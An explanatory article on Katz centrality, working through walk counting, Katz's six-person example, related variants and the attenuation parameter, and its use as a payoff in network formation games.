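# Katz centrality and its use as a payoff in games of network formation

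## What are a network, a centrality score and a network formation game?

Katz centrality measures how influential a member of a network is. It counts the chains of links that lead out from the member, or in towards it, and gives long chains less weight than short ones. The idea dates to the early 1950s, when Leo Katz used it to rank the members of a network (Benzi and Klymko, 2013, *On the Limiting Behavior of Parameter-Dependent Network Centrality Measures*). Researchers have since also used such scores as payoffs in network formation games, which are models where members choose their own links and each tries to maximize its own score.

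### Links, walks and the matrix that counts them

A network is a set of members, such as people, firms, countries or web pages, together with the links between them. Mathematicians call a network a graph, its members nodes and its links edges. An undirected link runs both ways, so if Ann is Ben's cousin, Ben is Ann's cousin. A directed link runs one way, as when a scientist cites a colleague who has never cited her. Links may also have weights that record their strength, such as how many hours a week one person spends on another. Without weights, a link is either present or absent.

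The adjacency matrix, A, holds all of this in a square table. The entry in row i and column j is the strength of the link from member i to member j, and with unweighted links it is 1 or 0. (Some fields swap the rows and the columns, so formulas from different papers do not always match at first sight.) Suppose three members stand in a line, with undirected links between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but none between 1 and 3. Then A is:

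| A | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| from 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| from 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Katz centrality counts walks, which are sequences of links followed end to end. A walk may revisit members and reuse links. A path is a walk that visits no member twice. In the line, 1–2–3 is both a walk and a path, while 1–2–1 is only a walk. The line has no path longer than two links, but it has walks of every length, because a walk can go back and forth any number of times.

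Multiplying A by itself counts the walks of two links. To get from 1 to 3 in two links, a walk must stop somewhere on the way, and there are three candidates for the stop. So the entry of A² in row 1 and column 3 is a sum of three products: (1 to 1) × (1 to 3), plus (1 to 2) × (2 to 3), plus (1 to 3) × (3 to 3). A product is 1 only if both of its links exist. Here that gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, the walk through member 2. The whole table is:

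| A² | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| from 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| from 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 2 in the middle is the number of round trips from member 2, one through member 1 and one through member 3. In general, each entry of A^k is the number of walks of k links from one member to another, or back to the same member. When links have weights, each entry is the sum of the weights of those walks, and a walk's weight is the product of the weights of its links. For example, a link of weight 0.5 followed by a link of weight 0.4 makes a walk of weight 0.2.

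Adding up all the entries gives the total number of walks of a given length. The line has 4 walks of one link, then 6, 8, 12, 16 and 24 walks of two to six links. The total doubles each time the walks get two links longer, so it grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, per link on average. A link between members 1 and 3 would turn the line into a triangle, with totals of 6, 12, 24 and 48 and a growth factor of 2. This long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of A.

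An eigenvalue has a simple meaning in a network. Give the three members of the line the numbers 1, √2 and 1, then replace each member's number by the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The result is √2, 2 and √2, which is the old list with every number multiplied by √2. A factor that rescales some list in this way, leaving its proportions alone, is an eigenvalue of A. An undirected network has several, up to one per member, and the total number of walks is a sum of their powers, each times a constant, by a theorem that *Walks and the spectral radius of graphs* restates. For long walks the largest eigenvalue swamps the smaller ones. (The line also has an eigenvalue of −√2. That is why its totals grow by 1.5 and 1.33 in alternation instead of by 1.41 every time.)

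*Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) gives the largest eigenvalue for two kinds of network. It is k in a connected network where everyone has k links, and √m in a star, where m outer members each have a single link to a central one. So a star with 100 outer members has the same growth factor, 10, as a network where everyone has ten links, although the average member of the star has only about two links. In a directed network, the growth factor can be 0. For example, if the only links run from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, there is one walk of two links and none of three or more. A score that adds up walks of every length exists only if it discounts longer walks faster than the growth factor multiplies them.

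### What a centrality score is for

A centrality score gives each member of a network a number, which is used to rank the members by importance. In Benzi and Klymko's account, a member is important if its score is high relative to the scores of the others. Their examples include essential proteins in a cell, keystone species in an ecosystem and authoritative pages on the web. An observer can often pick out the important members by eye in a network of ten, but not in a network of a million.

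Different centrality scores measure different kinds of importance. Degree centrality is the number of links a member has. Betweenness centrality measures how often a member lies on the shortest paths between others, and closeness centrality measures how near it is to everyone else. These scores can rank members differently. Suppose there are two trios of friends, each of whom knows the other two in their trio, and a seventh person who knows exactly one member of each trio. Those two contacts have three links each and the seventh person has only two, so the contacts have higher degree. But the seventh person has higher betweenness, because all nine shortest paths between the trios run through them, while only eight shortest paths run through each contact. Degree is the better guide to who will hear a rumour first-hand from an acquaintance, and betweenness is the better guide to whose absence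 would cut the network in two.

In practice the scores often disagree less than this, and Benzi and Klymko note that different scores tend to produce highly correlated rankings, at least near the top. In a directed network, a member can matter as a broadcaster, with many walks leading out from it, or as a receiver, with many walks leading in, and Katz centrality has a form for each role. For example, a page of links to every newspaper in a country may be an excellent broadcaster but receive no links itself.

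### Choosing links as a game

A centrality score describes an existing network, while a network formation game models how a network forms. The players are the network's members, which can be people, firms or countries (Jackson 2003, *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*). Each player chooses which links to make, or how much weight to put on them. Together, these choices produce a network, and each player receives a payoff, a number that depends on the network and that the player wants to maximize. Because the payoff depends on everyone's links, a player's best choice depends on what the others do.

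A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others have chosen. A player may have more than one. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The usual model of how players might reach an equilibrium is best-response dynamics, in which players take turns switching to a best response to the others' current choices.

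In a small network formation game, three players can start directed links to one another without needing permission. Each link lowers the payoff of the player who starts it by 0.3, and each player's payoff rises by 1 for every other player it can reach by following links. The game begins with no links.

1. Player 1 moves. Nobody else has any links to exploit, so its best response is to link to both 2 and 3, for a payoff of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4.
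2. Player 2 moves. It needs only a link to player 1, because player 1's links lead on to 3. Its payoff is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7.
3. Player 3 moves. A link to player 1 leads on to 2, and a link to player 2 leads on to 1, so it has two best responses, each worth 1.7. Say it picks player 2.
4. Player 1 moves again. A single link to player 3 now leads on to 2, so it drops its link to 2 and its payoff rises from 1.4 to 1.7.

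The links now form a ring, from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1. No player can do better by changing only their own links, so this is a Nash equilibrium and the process stops. If player 3 had picked player 1 at the third step, the process would have stopped then, at a different equilibrium in which player 1 pays for two links and earns less than the others. A game can have more than one equilibrium, and a tie or the order of moves can determine which one the process reaches.

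The example is a simpler variant of the model in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (Bala and Goyal, 2000), where a link gives access to what the other player can reach and only the player who starts it pays. The paper shows that self-interested linking leads rapidly to an equilibrium network in many circumstances, and that the resulting networks have simple shapes such as the ring (which it calls a wheel) and the star. The same tools apply to weighted links. In *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (Balaji R, Wankhede and Tallapragada, 2026), each agent divides a limited budget among its outgoing links, and its payoff is its Katz centrality. The network forms through best-response dynamics in which the agents may move in any order.

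### Links that need consent

This works because one player can create a link alone. But many links, such as friendships and trade agreements, exist only if both sides want them, and Nash equilibrium gives odd results for such links.

In a game that Roger Myerson proposed in 1991, and that Jackson describes in the survey, each player announces whom it wants to link to, and a link forms only if both players name each other. Suppose two players would each gain 2 from a link between them. If they name each other, each gets 2, and this is a Nash equilibrium. If neither names the other, that is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing only its own announcement. The empty network is always a Nash equilibrium in this game, whatever the links are worth, because the definition considers only changes by one player at a time, not changes that two players agree on.

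Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, dropped the announcements and defined stability directly on the network. A network is pairwise stable if it meets two conditions:

- no player would gain by cutting one of its links;
- for every pair without a link, if one of the two would gain from adding it, the other would lose.

A player can cut a link alone, but adding one requires both players to agree. A player who is indifferent to a new link counts as agreeing to it. In the two-player example, the empty network now fails the second condition, and only the linked pair is stable.

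A three-player example illustrates pairwise stability. Suppose each player gains 0.5 for a direct neighbour and 0.25 for someone two links away, and loses 0.3 for each of its own links (an instance of Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model). In the line 1–2–3, each end player gets 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.3 = 0.45, and the middle player gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The line is pairwise stable. Cutting a link would reduce an end player's payoff to 0 or the middle player's to 0.2, and linking the two ends would reduce each of their payoffs to 0.4. The triangle is not stable, because any player can go from 0.4 to 0.45 by cutting a link. A single link with the third player left out is not stable either, because linking that player to one of the others would raise both of their payoffs. The line is therefore the only stable shape, although any of the three players may be in the middle.

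With four players and the same numbers, the pairwise stable network is no longer unique. A star and a ring of all four players are both pairwise stable, so stability alone does not determine which will form. The star has the higher total payoff, 2.7 against 2.6.

The concept has weaknesses, which its inventors discuss, as does Jackson in a later survey. It tests one link at a time, so a network can count as stable even if a player would gain by cutting two links at once, or three players would gain by rearranging their links together. A stable network also may not exist. Jackson gives an example, from joint work with Alison Watts, in which four traders start as two pairs, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and earn 7 each. Players 2 and 3 link because that raises both of their payoffs to 8. Player 3 then drops player 4 and earns 11. This leaves player 2 with 6, so player 2 drops player 3 to return to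 7. Players 3 and 4, who now have no links and earn nothing, link again, which restores the original network.

Whether Nash equilibrium or pairwise stability is the right concept depends on whether a link needs the consent of both sides. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, lists marriage, friendship and alliances as links that need consent, and advertising and links to web sites as links that one side can make alone. He considers consent the more common case in economics. *Building social networks under consent* (2019) goes further and criticizes one-sided links for their "unnatural social foundations". That criticism is fair for a model of friendship, but it hardly applies to a model of citations, web links or spending on advertising, where the target has no veto and pairwise stability would add a condition that the real situation lacks. Balaji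 R and colleagues use Nash equilibrium because each agent in their model decides alone how much weight to put on each of its outgoing links.

Such games are harder to predict than a contest for the most links because their payoffs depend on walks. A player controls only the links it makes itself, but a walk that starts with one of them continues along links that other players chose. The value of linking to another player therefore depends on where that player's links lead. Which networks form when players choose their links to gain influence, and influence is measured by walks?

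## How does Katz centrality turn walks into a score?

Leo Katz devised his score to fix a fault in how researchers measured status. They asked each member of a group to name others, for example the people who "really know what is going on", and ranked everyone by how many people named them. Katz (1953), in *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis*, compared this to a popularity contest, because a vote from someone nobody respects counts as much as a vote from the group's leader. An investigator who distrusted the count could only pick out the real leaders through a near-anthropological study of the group. Katz wanted an index that depends on how many people choose a member, and also on the status of those people, the status of the people who choose them, and so on.

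So Katz added indirect choices to the direct ones. If Ed chooses Dora and Dora chooses Ann, a walk of two links runs from Ed to Ann. Katz thought this should raise Ann's status, but by less than a direct choice would. He assumed that each link is effective with the same probability α, called the attenuation parameter, independently of the other links. A walk of k links then works with probability α^k, which Katz used as its weight. He admitted that the assumption was not strictly true but considered it a reasonable first approximation. He also expected α to vary with the group and the topic. For example, a garden club might be more interested than a chamber of commerce in news that the new school principal is handsome and unmarried, but less interested in news about credit rules.

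### The sum and its shortcut

Katz's example is an invented group of six people, whom he labels A to F. The names Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora, Ed and Fay replace his labels here to avoid confusion with the matrix A. A 1 in the table means that the person in that row chooses the person in that column.

| A | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
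| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dora | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The totals are the column sums of A, and they are the popularity count that Katz distrusted. The column sums of A² count the two-link walks that arrive at each person. Only Dora and Fay choose Ann, so a two-link walk to Ann must first reach one of them. Three links arrive at Dora and four at Fay, which makes seven two-link walks to Ann. The same rule gives each longer count from the one before it:

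| Walks that arrive at | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one link | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| two links | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| three links | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 12 |

A person's Katz centrality, c, is α times the first count, plus α² times the second, plus α³ times the third, and so on without end. With α = 1/2, Ann's score begins 1 + 1.75 + 1.375.

Nobody has to add up the endless sum term by term. Let T stand for the whole weighted sum of matrices, αA + α²A² + α³A³ + …. Multiplying T by αA moves every term one place along, which gives α²A² + α³A³ + …, or T without its first term. So αA × T = T − αA, and rearranging gives (I − αA) × T = αA. Here I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere and leaves any matrix unchanged when multiplied by it. Solving for T gives the closed form:

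T = (I − αA)⁻¹ − I

The exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − αA. The same rule holds for ordinary numbers, for example 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/(1 − 1/2) − 1 = 1. The formula gives the sum of the walks only if α is small enough for the sum to be finite.

The column sums of T are the scores, and Katz found them without computing an inverse either. The scores satisfy a simple recursion, in which i runs over all the members:

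c_j = sum over i of α A_ij (1 + c_i)

Every walk that arrives at Ann ends with a link from somebody who chooses her, say Dora. The walk is either that link alone, with weight α, or a walk to Dora followed by that link, with weight α times that of the walk to Dora. Dora's score is the total weight of all walks that arrive at her, so she contributes α(1 + her score) to Ann's score. Ann's score is the sum of these contributions from everyone who chooses her. This gives one equation per member, and solving the equations together gives all the scores.

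### Why Ann comes first

Katz set α to 1/2, partly because computing by hand is easier when 1/α is a whole number. Doubling both sides of each equation removes the fractions:

- 2 × Ann = 2 + Dora + Fay
- 2 × Ben = 1 + Carl
- 2 × Carl = 1 + Ben
- 2 × Dora = 3 + Carl + Ed + Fay
- 2 × Ed = 1 + Dora
- 2 × Fay = 4 + Ann + Ben + Carl + Ed

The number that starts each right-hand side is the person's count of direct choices. The second and third equations involve only Ben and Carl, and both scores come out as 1. The other four scores can then be written in terms of Dora's. The fifth equation gives Ed = 0.5 × Dora + 0.5, the fourth gives Fay = 1.5 × Dora − 4.5, and the first gives Ann = 1.25 × Dora − 1.25. Putting these into the last equation gives Dora = 11.4, and the rest follow:

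| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choices | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Katz centrality | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 12.6 |

Ann has the highest score although only two people choose her, because those two, Dora and Fay, have high scores themselves. Dora contributes (1 + 11.4)/2 = 6.2 to Ann's score and Fay contributes (1 + 12.6)/2 = 6.8. Four people choose Fay, but Ben and Carl add only 1 each and Ed adds 3.6. More than half of Fay's score, 7 out of 12.6, comes from Ann. Ed, Ben and Carl have one chooser each, but Ed scores higher because his is Dora, while Ben's is Carl and Carl's is Ben.

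Ann's lead over Fay is narrow and depends on long walks. If the sum stopped after walks of eight links, Fay would still be ahead, 9.22 to 9.15. Adding the nine-link walks puts Ann ahead. Long walks matter this much because 1/2 is not far below the largest α that this group allows.

Katz then rescaled the scores. The usual popularity index divides a person's direct choices by n − 1, the number of other people in a group of n, so that it gives the share of possible choices. By analogy, Katz divided his scores by the weighted number of chains that could arrive at one person if everyone chose everyone:

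m = α(n − 1) + α²(n − 1)(n − 2) + α³(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) + …

For six people and α = 1/2, this is 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 + 7.5 + 3.75 = 26.25. Katz approximated this sum by (n − 1)! × α^(n−1) × e^(1/α), which gives 27.71 here and is more accurate for larger groups. Dividing the scores by 27.71 gives 0.47, 0.04, 0.04, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.45, compared with 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8 on the popularity index.

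Dividing every score by Katz's m leaves the ranking unchanged, but the result is not a share, because m counts only paths, in which nobody appears twice, while the scores count all walks. In a group of six who all choose each other, with α = 1/6, everyone scores 5 and m is about 1.77. Each person's result is therefore about 2.8, whereas a share can't exceed 1.

Katz concluded that every change from the popularity index was in the right direction. This is weak evidence for the score, because he made up the group and decided beforehand that the index underrated Ann. His example illustrates how the score works but cannot show that it finds the leaders of a real group.

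### Is the score a probability?

Katz's weights are probabilities, and adding the probabilities of several events gives the expected number that happen, not the probability that at least one does. A score can therefore exceed 1, as Ann's score of 13 does. For example, Ed's choice can reach Ann in two links through Dora or through Fay. Each route works with probability 1/4, so the expected number of working routes is 1/2. The probability that at least one works is 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, or about 0.44.

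Walks that reuse a link cause a further problem. Only Carl chooses Ben and only Ben chooses Carl, so exactly one walk of each length arrives at Ben, and his score is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The walks after the first all go back and forth over the same two links. Katz's rule gives the walk Carl–Ben–Carl–Ben a weight of 1/8, as if it involved three independent trials. But if each link either works or does not, this walk works with probability 1/4, because it needs only two different links to work. Whenever both links work, all the longer walks work too, so the expected number of working walks would be infinite.

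Suppose that everyone starts one piece of news, and that in each period people pass on what they heard in the previous period, with an independent probability α for each contact. Katz centrality is then the expected total number of times that a person hears news. On average, Ben hears Carl's news 2/3 times and his own news 1/3 times, which adds up to his score of 1. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, use this kind of process to define diffusion centrality, the expected number of times that others hear a piece of news from a given source within a fixed number of periods. If the number of periods is unlimited and the passing probabilities are low enough, diffusion centrality equals the Katz sum. They use the term "echo" for news that returns to people who have already heard it.

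Bramoullé and Genicot (2024) show that for this count to hold, people must pass on every message they received in the last period, as many times as they received it, and ignore older messages. Few people share news this way. *Influence and Connectivity in Networks* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) explicitly assumes the same rule, so someone who hears the news from s sources starts s independent transmissions.

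Walks that visit somebody more than once make up most of the scores in Katz's example. If only paths count, Ann's score falls by nearly three quarters, from 13 to about 3.6, and Fay's falls from 12.6 to 3.5. The order of the six people stays the same.

Several authors have replaced the expected count for this reason. *A Typology of Social Capital and Associated Network Measures* (2017) describes communication centrality, which adds up the probabilities that each other member ever hears the news. Calculating it takes some simulation because overlapping routes do not succeed or fail independently. *Social Macroeconomics* (2019) proposes word-of-mouth centrality, the average probability that another member receives a signal, to avoid counting a signal twice. Bramoullé and Genicot keep the expected count but stop the sender, the receiver or both from passing the message on again. Their example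 is a victim of bullying, who is unlikely to spread the rumour. When neither end passes the message on, the correlation between the new scores and diffusion centrality falls as the transmission probability rises, and in some networks it becomes negative.

The *Typology* notes that the expected number of times a person hears a piece of news may be a better measure than the probability of hearing it at all if people respond more to news they hear several times. The probability is better if one hearing is enough, as with the date of a meeting. The choice also matters when the score is used as a payoff, because under the expected count a player gains from walks that go back and forth between itself and one partner, as well as from walks that reach somebody new.

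### Walks that arrive and walks that leave

Katz added up columns because he wanted to know whom the group looks up to. This is the receive form of the score, which counts the walks that arrive at a member. Adding up the rows instead gives the broadcast form, which counts the walks that leave a member:

c_i = sum over j of α A_ij (1 + c_j)

In words, each member that i links to contributes α times one plus its own score. The two forms are the same in an undirected network, but they can be almost opposites in a directed one. In Katz's group, with α = 1/2, the scores are:

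| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive form | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| Broadcast form | 3.4 | 10.2 | 12.6 | 6.2 | 7 | 5.8 |

Ann drops from first to last because she chooses only Fay. Carl rises from a tie for last with Ben to first because he makes three choices and nobody else makes more than two. Both rows add up to 45.2 because every walk has one start and one end.

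Papers name the two forms inconsistently. In Benzi and Klymko, the broadcast score is the row sum. *Network broadcast analysis and control of turbulent flows* (2020) instead takes the column sum as the broadcast score, and *A control analysis perspective on Katz centrality* (2017) uses the column sum for a node's "sender" property. The labels in the latter two papers would fit a matrix that lists the senders in its columns.

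The meaning of a link also matters. Bonacich and Lloyd (2001), in *Eigenvector-like measures of centrality for asymmetric relations*, put a 1 in row i and column j if i nominates j as powerful or if j influences i. Column sums then measure influence, even though influence runs against the direction of the links. Vigna (2009), in *Spectral Ranking*, recommends columns if the matrix records endorsements and rows if it records influence or victories. In a game where players choose their own outgoing links, they control the broadcast form more directly, because every walk it counts for a player begins with a link that the player chose.

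### Walks of length zero, and the versions of Hubbell and Bonacich

Many authors start the sum one step earlier and count the walk of length zero, which begins and ends at a member without using any link. Each member has exactly one, with weight α⁰ = 1. This version is Katz-Bonacich centrality, b, and the relation is exact:

b = 1 + c

Its closed form is simpler, because the −I disappears and b is a row or column sum of (I − αA)⁻¹. Bonacich and Lloyd derive the same score by giving every member one unit of status that does not depend on anybody else, then adding α times the statuses of the people who choose that member. They call the result alpha-centrality and show that it exceeds Katz's score by one.

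In Katz's group, the members' values of b are 14, 2, 2, 12.4, 7.2 and 13.6. Adding 1 to every score changes neither the ranking nor the gaps between members, and if the score is a payoff, it doesn't change any player's best response. It does change ratios, so Ann's c is 13 times Ben's but her b is only 7 times his.

The names don't reliably show which version an author means. *Distribution of centrality measures on undirected random networks via cavity method* (2024) gives both and distinguishes them. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of centrality scores, presents the sum from length one and the closed form for b as equivalent, although they differ by 1. Banerjee and colleagues use the name Katz–Bonacich for a sum that starts at length one and therefore equals c.

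The difference matters more when members bring unequal status from outside the network. In 1965 Hubbell proposed a model in which links can have fractional or negative strength. Bonacich and Lloyd write its equation as S = E + WS, where S is the vector of members' statuses, E is the vector of the status each member has from outside, and W is the matrix of link weights. The equation has no α because the weights in W are already small enough to keep the sum finite. If every entry of E is 1 and W is the matrix of links multiplied by α, then S equals b.

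Vigna points out that when people have unequal outside status, counting walks from length zero can rank them differently than counting from length one. Suppose Ben starts with 3 units and Carl with 1, and α is still 1/2. Counting from length zero, Ben's total is 4.67 and Carl's is 3.33. Counting from length one leaves out the units they started with, so Ben has 1.67 and Carl has 2.33. Carl gets more from the network because the person who chooses him has higher status.

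Phillip Bonacich's 1987 version has the same form as Katz's, with two differences. His sum gives direct links a weight of 1, two-link walks a weight of α, and so on, so his scores are Katz's divided by α. (*Zoo of Centralities* inverts this factor.) He also allowed α to be negative. Bonacich and Lloyd explain that he wanted a score for networks of exchange, where a link to a well-connected partner can be a weakness because that partner has other people to trade with.

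In the line 1–2–3 from the previous section, α = 1/2 gives Bonacich scores of 4, 6 and 4, and α = −1/2 gives 0, 2 and 0. With the negative α, walks of even length count against a member. The two end members lose everything they gain from their single link because their only partner has someone else to trade with.

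## What does the attenuation parameter change?

The attenuation parameter, α, determines whether members score higher for having many direct links or for having links to well-linked people. In Katz's group, Ann ranks first when α is 1/2 and third, behind Fay and Dora, when α is 1/4, even though everyone's choices are the same. The upper limit on α depends on the network.

### Why the sum can be infinite

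In a network of three friends who all know each other, each member starts 2 walks of one link, 4 of two links, 8 of three links, and so on. Katz centrality multiplies these counts by α, α², α³ and so on, then adds the results. With α = 0.4, the terms are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, and they add up to 4. With α = 0.5 every term is 1, and with α = 0.6 each term is larger than the one before, so in both cases the sum grows without limit.

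α has an upper limit in every network where some walk returns to its starting point. For long walks, each extra link multiplies the number of walks by about λ, the largest eigenvalue of A, and the weight of each walk by α. Each extra link therefore changes the contribution to the sum by a factor of about αλ, and the sum is finite only if α is below 1/λ. In Katz's group, λ is about 1.684, so the limit is about 0.594. A network where no walk returns to its start has no such limit, because its walks have a maximum length.

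The closed form still produces a number when α is too large for the sum to converge. For the triangle it reduces to c = 2α/(1 − 2α), which gives −6 at α = 0.6, although the true sum is infinite. Solving the equations without checking the limit on α can therefore give a meaningless result.

Some members can have finite scores while others have infinite ones. At α = 0.6 Ann's score is infinite but Ben's is 1.5, because exactly one walk of each length ends at him. If every member can reach every other, though, one infinite score makes all of them infinite, as Banerjee and colleagues note.

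### What happens at the two ends of the range

In the line 1–2–3, the ratio of the middle member's score to an end member's score is 2(1 + α)/(1 + 2α). When α is close to 0, this ratio is close to 2, the ratio of their numbers of links. When α is close to its limit, 1/√2, the ratio is close to √2. The three scores are then nearly in the proportions 1, √2 and 1, which are the line's eigenvector centrality, a score in which each member's value is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' values.

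Every connected, undirected network behaves like this. For small α the proof takes one division. Let d be a member's number of links and w the number of two-link walks that start at it. Then:

c = αd + α²w + …, so c/α = d + αw + …

Dividing every score by α does not change the ranking. As α goes to 0, every term after d in the divided score vanishes, so a member with more links ranks above one with fewer once α is small enough. If two members have the same number of links, the one with the larger w ranks higher. At α = 0 every score is 0, so all members tie.

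For large α, the proof uses the eigenvectors of A, which are the lists of numbers that A only rescales. Call them q₁, q₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, where λ₁ is the largest. In an undirected network, any list of numbers is a sum of multiples of these eigenvectors, so the list with a 1 for every member is s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …. Each multiplication by A multiplies each part by its own eigenvalue. Adding up the walks of all lengths then gives one geometric series per part:

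c = s₁ × αλ₁/(1 − αλ₁) × q₁ + s₂ × αλ₂/(1 − αλ₂) × q₂ + …

As α approaches 1/λ₁, only the first denominator goes to 0. The first part therefore outgrows the rest, and the proportions of the scores approach those of q₁, which is eigenvector centrality. Bonacich and Lloyd give essentially this argument.

Benzi and Klymko prove both limits for a wider class of scores, including one that divides the weight of each walk of k links by k factorial. Their results also cover weighted networks and directed networks where everyone can reach everyone. In the directed case, the broadcast form goes from the number of outgoing links to one eigenvector of A, and the receive form goes from the number of incoming links to another. They also show that the upper limit stays the same when any positive starting amounts replace the 1s.

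They interpret the number of links as a measure of local influence and eigenvector centrality as a measure of global influence, because the latter gives the share of very long walks that start at a member. α adjusts the balance between the two. Near its upper limit, tiny changes in α change the scores enormously but barely affect the ranking, because all the large scores grow in nearly fixed proportions.

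### How the order changes in Katz's group

These are the scores in the receive form for several values of α:

| α | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora | Ed | Fay | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.46 | Fay, Dora, Ann |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1.63 | Fay, Dora, Ann |
| 0.4 | 4.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 4.18 | 2.07 | 4.70 | Fay, Ann, Dora |
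| 0.5 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 11.4 | 6.2 | 12.6 | Ann, Fay, Dora |
| 0.59 | 430 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 348 | 206 | 379 | Ann, Fay, Dora |

As α rises, Ann's score passes Dora's at α ≈ 0.355 and Fay's at α ≈ 0.47. Each choice adds α × (1 + the chooser's score) to the score of the person chosen. Fay chooses both Ann and Dora, so she adds the same amount to each. Ann's only other chooser is Dora, and Dora's other choosers are Carl and Ed. Ann therefore leads Dora when Dora's choice adds more than Carl's and Ed's combined. Divided by α, these amounts are 2.39 and 2.93 at α = 0.25, and 5.18 and 4.74 at α = 0.4.

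The ranking can also flip in a simple chain of command. Michael Taylor complained that Katz's index would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president of the organization. Bonacich (1987) works through a case of this kind in *Power and Centrality*. Suppose the president has one subordinate, the head of the pool, who has two secretaries. In the broadcast form the head scores 2α and the president scores α + 2α², so the head ranks higher if α is below 1/2 and the president if it is above. The index does rank the head higher, as Taylor complained, when orders rarely travel beyond one level, but in such an organization the head may really have more influence.

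### How much α matters in real networks

Benzi and Klymko tested the limits on eleven undirected networks, including a 34-member karate club, yeast proteins, part of the internet, Minnesota's roads and 9,877 physicists linked by joint papers. They computed the scores at values of α from 1% of its upper limit to just below that limit and compared the rankings with those by degree and eigenvector centrality.

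Their measure of disagreement is the intersection distance. It compares the top name in each list, then the top two, the top three, and so on, finds the share of names not in common each time, and averages these shares. For example, the top three in Katz's group are Fay, Dora, Ann at α = 0.25 and Ann, Fay, Dora at α = 0.5. The top names differ (1), the top twos share one name of two (0.5), and the top threes contain the same people (0), so the distance is 0.5. The distance ranges from 0 for identical orders to 1 for lists with no names in common.

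In the undirected networks, the Katz ranking stayed close to the degree ranking until α was about half its limit, and it was close to the eigenvector centrality ranking above about 90%. Benzi and Klymko conclude that Katz centrality adds the most information between 50% and 90% of the limit. Outside that range, degree or eigenvector centrality gives nearly the same ranking with less computation.

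The distance from each value of α to the next was small, always below 0.08, and the ten highest-ranked physicists were the same, in the same order, at every α. So α can cause a reversal like the one in Katz's group, but it usually doesn't do so at the top of a large network.

The ranking approaches eigenvector centrality faster when the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is larger. In the formula for c, the factor on the second eigenvector is λ₂(1 − αλ₁)/(λ₁(1 − αλ₂)) times the factor on the first. When α is 90% of its limit, this ratio is about 0.13 in the internet network, whose two largest eigenvalues are 46.9 and 27.8, and 0.998 in the Minnesota road network, where they are 3.2324 and 3.2319. In the road network, α would have to reach about 99.998% of its limit for the ratio to fall to 0.13. As the theory predicts, the road network was the slowest of the eleven to converge.

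The 90% figure is therefore a rule of thumb, and it failed in one of the two directed networks that Benzi and Klymko tested. For votes among Wikipedia editors, the distance from eigenvector centrality fell from 0.1 to essentially 0 as α rose to 99% of its limit. For web pages at Stanford's computer science department, it fell only from about 0.47 to 0.24.

### Choosing a value

Katz assumed that an investigator would know α "by investigation or omniscience", but he also suggested keeping 1/α between λ and about 2λ in practice. This puts α between about half its limit and the limit, nearly the same range that Benzi and Klymko recommended sixty years later. Katz based his range on some experience with computations, while Benzi and Klymko based theirs on where the ranking differs most from two simpler ones. Neither reason is evidence about how fast influence fades in a real group. *Comparing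 Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (2026) partly follows the recommended range, using values at 10%, 50% and 90% of the limit.

Many programs use a simpler default, 1/(1 + the largest degree). As van der Grinten, Bergamini and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable Katz Ranking Computation in Large Static and Dynamic Graphs*, the largest eigenvalue never exceeds the largest degree, so the sum is always finite, and the largest degree is much easier to find than an eigenvalue. The default also lets their algorithm bound the part of the sum it has not yet computed, so it can stop as soon as the bounds determine the ranking, without finding the exact scores.

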